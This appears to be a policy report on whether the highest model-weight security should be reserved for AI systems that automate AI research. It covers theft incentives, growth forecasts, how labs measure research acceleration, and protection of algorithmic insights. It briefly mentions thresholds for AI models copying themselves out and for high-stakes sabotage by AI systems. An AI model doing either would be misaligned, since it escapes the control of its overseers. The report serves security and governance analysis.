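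The deadline argument is more convincing as advice about preparation. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so developers must start before anyone knows whether automated research will accelerate. They also describe their thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers for action. A company can treat research automation as the deadline for having its security ready and still apply that security earlier to a model that is dangerous for another reason.

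### What states would most want to steal

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies, is drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), names a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case. It argues that at this stage a leading model's economic value comes more and more from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. States would then have strong incentives to acquire the model, or to stop a rival from having it.

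This argument depends on what governments believe about the model. A state that expects the gain to compound may make the theft a top priority, even if the gain later fades, and a state that expects it to fade may still do so for the head start. This reasoning supports SL5 more directly than the companies' own arguments do, because SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by leading states.

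However, states could want other models just as much as those that can automate AI research. An intelligence agency might value a model with Astra's hacking ability more than one that would need a huge number of chips to be useful. The standard that Thiergart and colleagues propose allows for this, because it applies to any model that passes a capability threshold its developer has chosen, and that threshold need not be research automation.

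Banerjee suggests one reason a state might still wait to steal the best research model. If developers tighten their security after a theft, an attacker may get only one chance and would want to use it on the most valuable target. But Banerjee also thinks attackers may well get many chances, because security is hard. In that case a state has no reason to wait.

A state could also deny a rival the model without stealing it, by corrupting the training data or shutting down the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality. A rule that covers only the secrecy of weights would not address these attacks.

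### Time for safety work

A developer with a long lead can use part of it for testing and for alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. If a rival erases that lead by stealing the model's weights, the developer may feel unable to slow down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage and make racing worse. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the Task Force's senior director, lists gaining time for alignment research as one of the group's aims. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) summarises a set of policy ideas that includes extending the American lead to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research.

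The time a leader loses to a theft does not depend on *r*. If a rival with as many chips steals the weights and catches up with a leader that was six months ahead, the leader loses six months whether the gain compounds or fades. If the thief has a fifth of the leader's chips, the leader regains its six-month lead in eight or nine months, but only by working at full speed, which it wanted to avoid. Compounding makes the loss more serious because six months then contain more progress and may call for more safety work.

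But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe a common argument against slowing down, which is that alignment researchers learn most from the newest models, so their work would slow too. If that is right, using a lead to slow down would improve safety less than it seems.

Better security could even encourage racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, argues that a winner whose weights are easy to steal will not stay ahead for long, so securing the weights makes winning more valuable and losing worse. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* considers the extreme case in which anyone can steal any model. Nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage from training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for it.

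This effect would be strongest for research-automating models with compounding gains, because the winner's lead would keep growing. There is little sign of it so far. Companies are investing enormous sums even though, according to reviews relayed by EconoTimes, Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level three. Weak security has evidently not removed the incentive to race, though stronger security could still add to it. The forum post does not claim that securing weights is harmful overall.

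### A rule that rests on a forecast

The estimates of *r* tend to be above 1, which implies acceleration, but a plausible correction for scarce chips lowers them below 1. A rule that reserves the strongest security for models that can automate research, because their gains compound, would therefore depend on a forecast that nobody can yet check.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* wants SL5 for the weights once AI makes AI research ten times as fast, followed quickly by the same protection for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use inside the company. The commenter distinguishes between software progress becoming ten times as fast and AI supplying ten times as much research labour. In the second case, the commenter accepts that security against states may not be the most important thing if something other than labour mostly limits progress,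 but would still want SL5.

In the growth equation with λ at 0.75, ten times the research labour makes progress 5.6 times as fast. If computing power for experiments makes up two thirds of research inputs, the same labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. A model that supplies a tenfold workforce could therefore be extremely valuable or only moderately useful, and its owner might not know which when it has to set the model's security.

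Waiting for proof is unsafe, because nobody can recall stolen weights if the pessimists turn out to be right. The uncertainty is a good reason to give strong protection to models that can automate AI research, but not to reserve the top security level for them, since that would leave other dangerous models less protected.

### Harm without a feedback loop

A thief can do great harm with a model that is good at hacking or helping to build weapons, even without improving it. These abilities may also arrive before models can automate AI research. Chan and colleagues think AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before they become superhuman in general. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, is an early example.

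Supporters of the rule can answer, as Google does for hacking, that defenders can use AI too and society can adapt. This answer is weaker for biology, where defences take longer to put in place. Chan and colleagues warn that models with strong biological abilities could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

A single threshold also leaves models just below it without the strongest security. Suppose a developer moves to SL5 only when a model can fully automate research, and a thief steals the previous model, which is three months short of that. With the same chips and staff as the developer, the thief would reach full automation three months later. With a fifth of the chips, the thief would need about ten months, if the shortage slows research as much before automation as after. SL5 would then protect a model that the thief could soon match without another theft.

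One remedy is to have the strongest protection in place before AI research is fully automated. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar safety margin, with a large buffer between the capabilities that researchers must report to their leaders and those that would halt development. The LessWrong commenter's tenfold speed-up might serve as an earlier trigger, since people could still be doing part of the work at that point. But the earlier the trigger, the weaker the claim that only research automation justifies the strongest protection.

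### Protection that may fail, and what secrecy does

The LessWrong commenter considers weights secure against states if a leading state that made stealing them one of its top three cyberattacks of the year would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to get them within two years. Another commenter, jbash, doubts that any measures could achieve this for a file in constant use. Drawing on experience in formal security work, jbash also expects companies to refuse the strict isolation and supply-chain controls, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. In jbash's view, a company that fully applied the controls would more or less have to shut down, leaving AI development to whoever did not. Jbash would rather prepare for the consequences of theft, but has little hope that companies would do that either.

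These are one forum user's opinions, but the Task Force's own documents support part of the pessimism. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, the industry will probably not reach SL5 before it automates AI research. If so, requiring SL5 for any model that can automate AI research would amount to a halt in developing such models.

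Security that eventually fails can still be worth having, because it keeps out weaker attackers and slows the strongest ones. If a break-in takes two years instead of two months, freely available models may already have overtaken the stolen one. This benefit exists even if the gain from a theft fades, and it is a reason to treat SL5 as a target to work towards. Because security may fail, a plan for theft is also needed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run AI project have a specialised body to prepare diplomatic responses to several crises, including the theft of model weights.

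Another worry is that the strictest security would hide the most powerful models from everyone outside the developer. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo expects developers to keep a model with human-level abilities secret for months while it automates their research. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether it was safe, and they might gain unprecedented power. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress even though the Soviet Union found out about it.

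Secrecy may also lead to worse technical decisions. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* describes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that secret projects tend to settle disputes by politics instead of technical merit. People avoid changes of course that would embarrass their superiors. A project that makes small improvements to known technology may survive this, but one that attempts a great leap will probably make false starts, and failing to correct them can cripple it.

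Kokotajlo proposes guarding the weights and opening up almost everything else. The public would learn what the newest systems can do and see the developer's case that they are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the developer uses internally. Foreign rivals would learn some things sooner, but Kokotajlo thinks they would mostly find out anyway.

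Developers can publish test results under almost any level of security, but strong security makes outside access harder. Thiergart and colleagues want models under SL5 to run on a network with no external connections, so ten thousand researchers could not log in from their universities. They would have to work inside secure buildings, or the developer would have to run a copy on a less isolated system and accept more risk of theft. RAND's version of SL5 allows some outside access because it relaxes the isolation for models in production use.

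This objection is stronger if gains compound, because the only owner of a research-automating model could then far surpass everyone else, including its own government. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, and that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve those checks. Clymer and colleagues accept that proliferation might strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, but they would still be cautious until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. Theft, however, is a poor remedy, because it gives the model to another powerful organisation, probably an intelligence agency, and does nothing for the public.

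### If the gains fade

The table sorts the arguments by how much they depend on compounding.

| Argument | If the gain fades | If the gain compounds |
|---|---|---|
| *For the threshold* | | |
| A research model leads to other dangerous abilities | Holds for thieves with many chips | Holds, and the danger comes sooner |
| Stolen models improve after the theft | Holds if a catastrophic ability is only a short step away | Holds over longer distances, given enough chips |
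| States will try hardest to steal it | Holds if states value a head start | Stronger |
| Theft costs time for safety work | Holds | Stronger, since each month contains more progress |
| Its growing harm outweighs every other theft | Fails | Possible, but not certain |
| *Against the threshold* | | |
| The rule rests on a forecast | The forecast was wrong | The forecast was right, but nobody knew in advance |
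| Weapons and hacking models do harm first | Holds | Holds |
| Models just below the threshold lack protection | Holds | Stronger, since the thief soon catches up |
| SL5 may fail against a determined state | Holds | Holds, and failure costs more |
| Secrecy concentrates power | Holds | Stronger |

Four of the five arguments in favour still hold at least partly if the gains from automating research fade. They justify strong protection for models that can automate research, but they also apply to other models. A state may also value a hacking model highly, and a developer can also lose its lead if someone steals a model that does no research. The only argument for reserving the top level of security for research-automating models is that the harm from stealing one grows as its research gains compound, until it outweighs the harm from any other theft.

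Even if *r* is well above 1, this claim holds only if the thief has many chips and enough time to use them. A pathogen could kill millions of people before much compounding had happened. The claim might still convince someone who worries mainly about the long-term balance of power, but probably not someone who worries mainly about mass deaths in the next few years.

### Other rules

The simplest alternative is to require the same high standard for every leading model. The European Union's AI Act partly does this. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 55 obliges the providers of all general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect them from unauthorised access, release and theft. The accompanying Code of Practice also covers models that copy themselves out. But under the Code, providers set their security goals according to foreseeable threats and take proportionate measures,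 so the required level of security can differ between providers.

A uniform standard would require the same security level, such as SL4, for every model a company builds. Nobody would have to test for research ability or estimate *r*, and no model would sit just below a threshold. But companies would pay for elaborate protection of models that anyone could match with a free download a few months later. They might also press for a lower standard if it applied to everything they built.

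Banerjee doubts that weights are worth much when free models almost match them. This suggests another rule, which would scale security to a model's lead over what is publicly available. A secret internal model far ahead of the public ones would get the most protection, whatever it was good at. The developer could relax that protection as free models caught up. This rule works whether gains compound or fade, because it depends on what a thief would gain immediately.

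The lead would have to be measured in capability rather than months. At a continuous growth rate of 2 a year, a three-month lead means software 1.6 times as good. If progress became four times as fast, the same lead would mean software 7.4 times as good. The rule would also need a separate measurement for each dangerous ability, because free models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. It could still miss a model that is only slightly ahead overall but is the first that can help someone make a pathogen.

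A policy with several triggers would deal with that case. Each dangerous ability would have its own threshold and security level, and a model would get the highest level that any of its abilities calls for. The companies' policies already work roughly like this, and new triggers are easy to add. For example, Anthropic's thresholds include one for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, alongside those for weapons and automated research, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

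Under this rule, a model with Astra's abilities could get top-level security because of its hacking ability, and a later model could get it because of its research ability, even if it was useless for making weapons. Developers would have to run more tests, and the strictest level might soon apply to most leading models, since general-purpose systems tend to improve at many things together. Discounting abilities that free models already offer would reduce some of that burden.

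With several triggers, much less depends on *r*. If research gains compound, the research trigger should require a higher security level than the others. If they fade, it can require the same level as the triggers for the most dangerous weapons and hacking abilities. A mistake about *r* would then put one trigger at the wrong level, but a model that is dangerous for other reasons would still be protected.

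## How to tell that a model has reached the threshold

A separate threshold for research automation is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it. A developer can test hacking ability by giving a model a well-protected browser to attack. Testing whether a model could run a research department is harder, because that work takes months and its results also depend on staff, chips and luck. Developers therefore combine task-based tests with surveys of their employees and measurements of how fast their models are improving.

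### Anthropic's two tests

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it passes either the replacement test or the acceleration test. The evidence on replacement is indirect, because nobody will replace a whole research staff with a model just to test whether it could do their work at a competitive cost.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

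The acceleration test addresses that objection, since a model can pass it once automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a yearly gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

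Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of an 81-fold yearly gain. More productive researchers improve algorithms faster, but they do not make chips arrive faster. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and chips for experiments matter equally. In this model, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour. Doubling productivity would raise the yearly gain from 9-fold to about 14-fold, which is progress only 1.2 times as fast as normal.

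Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would have expected and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The trend must also point to further acceleration, and Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement but says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

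That clarification makes the test less suitable for deciding how well to protect the weights. Suppose a developer's supply of chips grows more slowly and AI makes up the difference. The overall pace stays the same, so the model does not meet the acceleration test. But a thief with plenty of chips and no comparable model would gain the full benefit of using the model for research.

### Why Google may go by its own experience

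Google designs its tests for most dangerous abilities conservatively, because an attacker may put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than Google's testers did. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does itself. It may therefore judge a model's ability to automate that research by how much the model has sped up Google's own work, as well as by formal evaluations.

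This is reasonable for a company of Google's size, but its experience could understate what a thief would gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the limiting step at Anthropic. A thief who skipped that review might get a larger speed-up from the same model, though with more errors. Staff also need time to learn to use a new model well, so its full effect may not show up for months.

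### What the companies report

Companies produce most of the published automation figures themselves. The table gives recent ones. The staff estimate comes from Cotra, and the others come from Pistillo and colleagues.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic | Whether the code was worth writing, and who decided what to build |
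| Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic (August 2026) | Anthropic, using ratings by its own models | How far the remaining work holds everything else up |
| 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday in research (November 2026) | OpenAI | Whether the agents' work led to better models |
| Roughly 12-fold boost from internal models | Anthropic staff, informally | Any comparison with measured results |

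The 26 per cent figure is the most relevant to the replacement test. But people still supervise and approve the work that AI leads, so even a share of 100 per cent would not show that Anthropic could do without its researchers. Pistillo and colleagues put the starting share at under 1 per cent in February, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1 per cent in March, though both cite the same Anthropic publication. Either way, the share rose more than 20-fold within about half a year.

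Code output is easier to count but is weaker evidence that a model has reached the threshold. Kwa, a METR researcher, examines an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If staff used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, output could at most double, however fast coding gets. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that other work limits coding less than this or that much of the extra code is worth less. One reader of Kwa's post described the second possibility at their own company, where staff could try more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

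According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI reported in a September 2026 account of its research acceleration that its agents' total running time far exceeded human working time, but it was uncertain how such counts relate to research progress. People still set the broader research directions. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. A model with such gaps could not yet replace the whole staff.

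Staff estimates of their own speed-up are the weakest evidence. In METR's (2026) survey on AI tool use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps. The 12-fold figure at Anthropic does fit Cotra's rough calculation that doubling the pace of progress now requires about ten times the research labour, but Cotra stresses that the tenfold estimate could be substantially higher or lower.

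### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The best outside evidence on the acceleration test comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

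That interval includes the threshold of 2, so the measurement cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

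Anthropic's own statements have moved closer to the threshold. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish that from the 2 needed to meet the test.

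The estimates in Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, also rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces them from at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

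Part of this disagreement is about the policy's wording, which counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company that measures a factor of 1.9 and finds no such bottleneck has good reason to expect a doubling.

### Indicators that are harder to misread

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why benchmarks are not enough. Most cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. A model that scores well may also not speed up work at a real company. The paper proposes using 14 measures together, since none tracks automation perfectly.

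A developer could make the replacement test less hypothetical by recording how its researchers divide their time, which would show what they still have to do themselves. It could also track how many researchers it employs and what share of its research budget goes to computing power and other capital instead of wages. If models could replace the staff at a competitive cost, spending would probably shift towards chips and hiring would probably slow. A company might keep hiring for other reasons, though, so a growing staff would be only weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

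Randomised trials that compare people with AI systems would give more direct evidence, but they take much more effort. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies start with headcount, computing use and capital share, which are fairly easy to collect. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so the group suggests that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry totals.

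Company-wide averages can also hide the first case of full automation. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may still be involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. They propose rating each type of task on a six-step scale of automation and flagging any line of research that AI leads from start to finish. A security team could treat this flag as an early sign that a stolen model might improve some part of its successor largely by itself.

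### Why the acceleration test comes late

A model's effect on research shows up in the capabilities of its successors. If a developer starts using a new model for research in January, that model's benchmark scores reflect research done before January. The next model's scores are the first that could reveal its contribution, and one unusually good successor might be a coincidence. By the time there is a trend, the developer has been using the original model for months, and a thief could have copied it at any point.

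The events of 2026 show how long this can take. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. It was published on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If progress was running at twice its old pace, those 16 weeks brought about as much progress as 32 weeks would have before. Anthropic knew more than the public in the meantime, but its private estimate in August was still inconclusive.

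People outside the company find out even later. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only to someone who can also see the internal models, which are the ones most worth stealing.

A developer that waits for proof of acceleration before strengthening its security starts too late, and building the stronger protection takes further time. It can start earlier by acting on expected acceleration, but then it has to rely on its own forecast. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration before they saw the data.

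### Earlier triggers and false alarms

An earlier trigger gives more time to prepare but causes more false alarms. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that these abilities did not call for the stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation.

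Benchmark scores can also suggest too early that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced research results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. No company had automated its research by then. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

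A trigger based only on the pace of progress would have gone off for the wrong reason. Epoch AI found that three of the four capability measures it studied had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Those models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new kind of model can more than double the pace without any automation of research, which is why Anthropic's test also requires a plausible link to automation. METR's findings show how hard it is to establish that link, since factors other than automation probably contributed more to the acceleration of late 2025 than they do now.

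The share of code that AI writes would have given some warning. It had passed 80 per cent at Anthropic by May 2026, about two months before the models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold. But a trigger at 80 per cent would have been arbitrary, as would one at 50 per cent, which would have gone off earlier. The share of work that AI leads is a better candidate because it was still low in February and has room to rise. A trigger at 10 per cent would have gone off between February and August.

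When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the main threshold before deciding how to respond. If the model is not very close, Google may simply raise the alert threshold. This makes false alarms less disruptive, so Google can set alert thresholds low, but it also lets the company explain away a correct warning. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For weight security, such a threshold could trigger the preparations that take a long time, while leaving the most burdensome restrictions until later.

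### Compounding or a one-off gain?

None of these thresholds shows whether a stolen model would give the thief a compounding gain, because a doubled pace measures speed at only one point, and progress could go very differently from there. The growth equation shows how long it would take to tell these outcomes apart. Suppose automation doubles a developer's software growth rate from 2 a year to 4 while computing power stays constant. The table compares the pace after that with the pace before automation. The first row assumes that AI gives a human staff a fixed boost while the staff keeps growing as before, with β at 1. The other rows assume full automation, with λ at 0.75.

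| What happens after the pace doubles | Six months later | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed boost to a human staff | 1.2 times the old pace | 1.1 |
| Full automation, *r* = 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full automation, *r* = 0.94 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Full automation, *r* = 1.07 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Full automation, *r* = 1.5 | 4.0 | Formula no longer valid |

Strong compounding would be obvious within six months. If *r* is near 1, the acceleration would not be obvious even after a year, because the pace would still be between 1.7 and 2.5 times the old one, and METR's confidence interval covers that whole range. Epoch AI has the same difficulty because several accelerating curves fit its data about equally well.

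If the pace of progress stayed doubled, that would at least rule out the fixed boost. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more to sustain the pace. But a developer can increase that contribution by giving its agents more chips, without improving the software, and a thief with a fixed stock of chips would not get that gain.

Telling whether a research speed-up is causing further speed-ups requires knowing how companies used their computing power. Chan and colleagues say a good estimate of *r* depends on how companies divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run automated AI researchers. Anthropic gave METR detailed data on training compute and research speed-ups, but according to Mowshowitz it redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Until companies share such figures, at least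 with governments or auditors, outsiders can learn that research has sped up but not whether that is causing it to speed up further.

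## Whether discoveries made by automated researchers need the same protection

A model that automates AI research keeps producing discoveries after its training ends. A rival that learns of these discoveries can use them to improve its own models without having the weights. A developer could therefore keep the weights secure and still lose its lead if the discoveries leak through notes, code or conversations.

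Writers on AI security have grouped research secrets with model weights since at least 2024, when *Situational Awareness* warned that the theft of either could cancel out American investment in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information in the field. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says developers should in principle protect the architecture and every stage of training, but expects attackers to target the finished weights first.

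### What an insight is and why it spreads

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's framework for protecting algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026. Their definition of an insight covers ideas that materially improve AI systems and the code that implements them, but not weights, raw data or general knowledge that is already public.

Some insights, such as the transformer design or a better way to clean data, concern training. Others improve a model after its main training run or make it cheaper to use. Techniques for improving a finished model often cost little to apply, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. Stealing these techniques could therefore help even a thief with few chips.

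Their example of what algorithms can do is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The budget comparison probably overstates the role of algorithms, because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

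A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but a training recipe may exist in code, in a document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. A valuable insight can be as easy to steal as a minor one. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares how much data an attacker would take in stealing secrets and in stealing weights. Dean's standard for protecting secrets is that an attacker should get no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most important kilobytes from the past month. Stealing the weights means moving about 2 terabytes. Dean says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but these figures give a factor of two billion.

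RAND lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain insights, in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from the earlier work on weights, and RAND added the other six mainly because people can pass on insights by communicating. The experts RAND consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who reveal something unintentionally. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some common mistakes by defenders.

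Ordinary breaches can expose this kind of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and companies discuss research by email. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission about a leak of Anthropic's code that April. The code included a routine for corrupting models built to copy Anthropic's product. Lohn assumes that Chinese readers noticed this defence, which they could learn about without having any weights.

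### The insight security levels

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. They add measures on top of weight security, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The main addition is compartmentalisation, dividing information into parts and letting each person see only the parts they need.

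| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private internal test models, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Informal need-to-know sharing, secure channels, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, sensitivity labels, monitoring for insider threats, no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Cryptographic separation between compartments, networks with no outside connection, reviews of publications, strict travel policies | Likely to reshape the organisation |
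| ISL5 | Vetted staff, no remote work on insights, no one working across the top compartments, on-site living quarters | Security comes before keeping work going |

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that applies SL4 to its weights and ISL2 to its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. They do not say which insights need which level, or estimate how much harm a particular theft would do.

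The levels draw on the views of 20 experts, who largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At higher levels, some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned the expensive physical measures, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, so the panel was probably better at judging attackers than how the rules would affect research. The main workshop also took place in May 2025, before AI did much of the research at leading companies.

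### One theft or a continuing leak

Anyone who steals a model's weights also gets the benefit of the discoveries its developer made before finishing it. If the model can automate research, the thief can use it to make the developer's later discoveries independently, but a thief with a fifth of the developer's chips needs 20 months to reproduce six months of those discoveries.

A leak of new discoveries can therefore keep a thief close to the owner when a single theft of the weights would leave it far behind. A thief with a fifth of the owner's chips that steals the weights once is 2.9 times behind after a year if *r* is 0.75, and 8.4 times behind if *r* is 1.5. If the thief also learned of every discovery three months late and could apply it immediately, it would be only 1.4 times behind in the first case and 2.4 times in the second, even without doing any research of its own.

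Stolen insights can also raise the value of models the thief already has, but a new training method helps only after the thief completes a training run with it. A run that takes the owner three months would take a thief with a fifth of the chips 15 months, unless the thief trained a smaller model.

Whether the weights or the discoveries are worth more to a thief depends on how much leaks. Suppose a thief has its own research-automating model and is six months behind the owner. It can steal the owner's current weights, or it can receive a leak of the owner's discoveries for a year while continuing its own research. The leak passes on a fixed share of the owner's proportional progress. If that share is a half, a 10 per cent improvement in the owner's software adds about 5 per cent to the thief's. The table gives the share at which the leak would be worth as much as the weights by the end of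 the year. It uses the same growth rates as before and leaves out training time.

| Thief's share of the owner's computing power | Leak needed, *r* = 1.5 | Leak needed, *r* = 1 | Leak needed, *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| One half | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| One fifth | 35% | 50% | 66% |
| One ninth | 34% | 50% | 68% |

When *r* is 1, the leak must pass on half of the owner's progress to make up a six-month deficit in twelve months. When *r* is 1.5, a smaller leak is enough, because the coming year's discoveries are worth much more than the last six months'. When *r* is 0.75, the leak must be larger, because more of the value is already in the weights. A leak of half of the owner's progress is therefore worth more than the weights if gains compound, and less if they fade.

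A thief's computing power makes only a modest difference to the shares in the table, but it also limits how many leaked discoveries the thief can use, because some improvements bring large gains only at large scale. By the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, a thief restricted to small training runs would get only 44 per cent of the owner's progress, measured in doublings, from a complete leak. If *r* is 1.5, such a thief with a ninth of the chips would need to receive about three quarters of everything it could use before the leak was worth more than the weights.

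A continuing leak of discoveries is most valuable to a well-equipped rival when gains compound. A thief without a model that can automate research would at first gain more from stealing the weights, because without them its research still depends on people.

The cost of running models also affects whether weights or discoveries need more protection. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the cost of training models stops growing while the computing power used to run them rises a hundredfold. Stealing weights would then save a thief only a small part of its total costs. An insight that halved the cost of running a model could be worth more to the thief than the weights, because the thief could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

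### When machines make the discoveries

Automation could reduce the number of people who know the secrets. Dean forecasts that about 2,000 employees at the leading American company will have access to its most important recent secrets through 2026. As AI takes over research in 2027, the company in the scenario cuts that number to 200 and then to about 100.

Dean assumes that 0.5 per cent of such staff secretly work for the other side, a rate based roughly on the Manhattan Project. If each person's risk is independent, a group of 2,000 almost certainly includes at least one informant. The chance is 63 per cent for 200 people, 39 per cent for 100 and 5 per cent for 10. Even a much smaller staff may therefore include someone who can keep leaking information, unless automation lets the company limit access to a handful of people.

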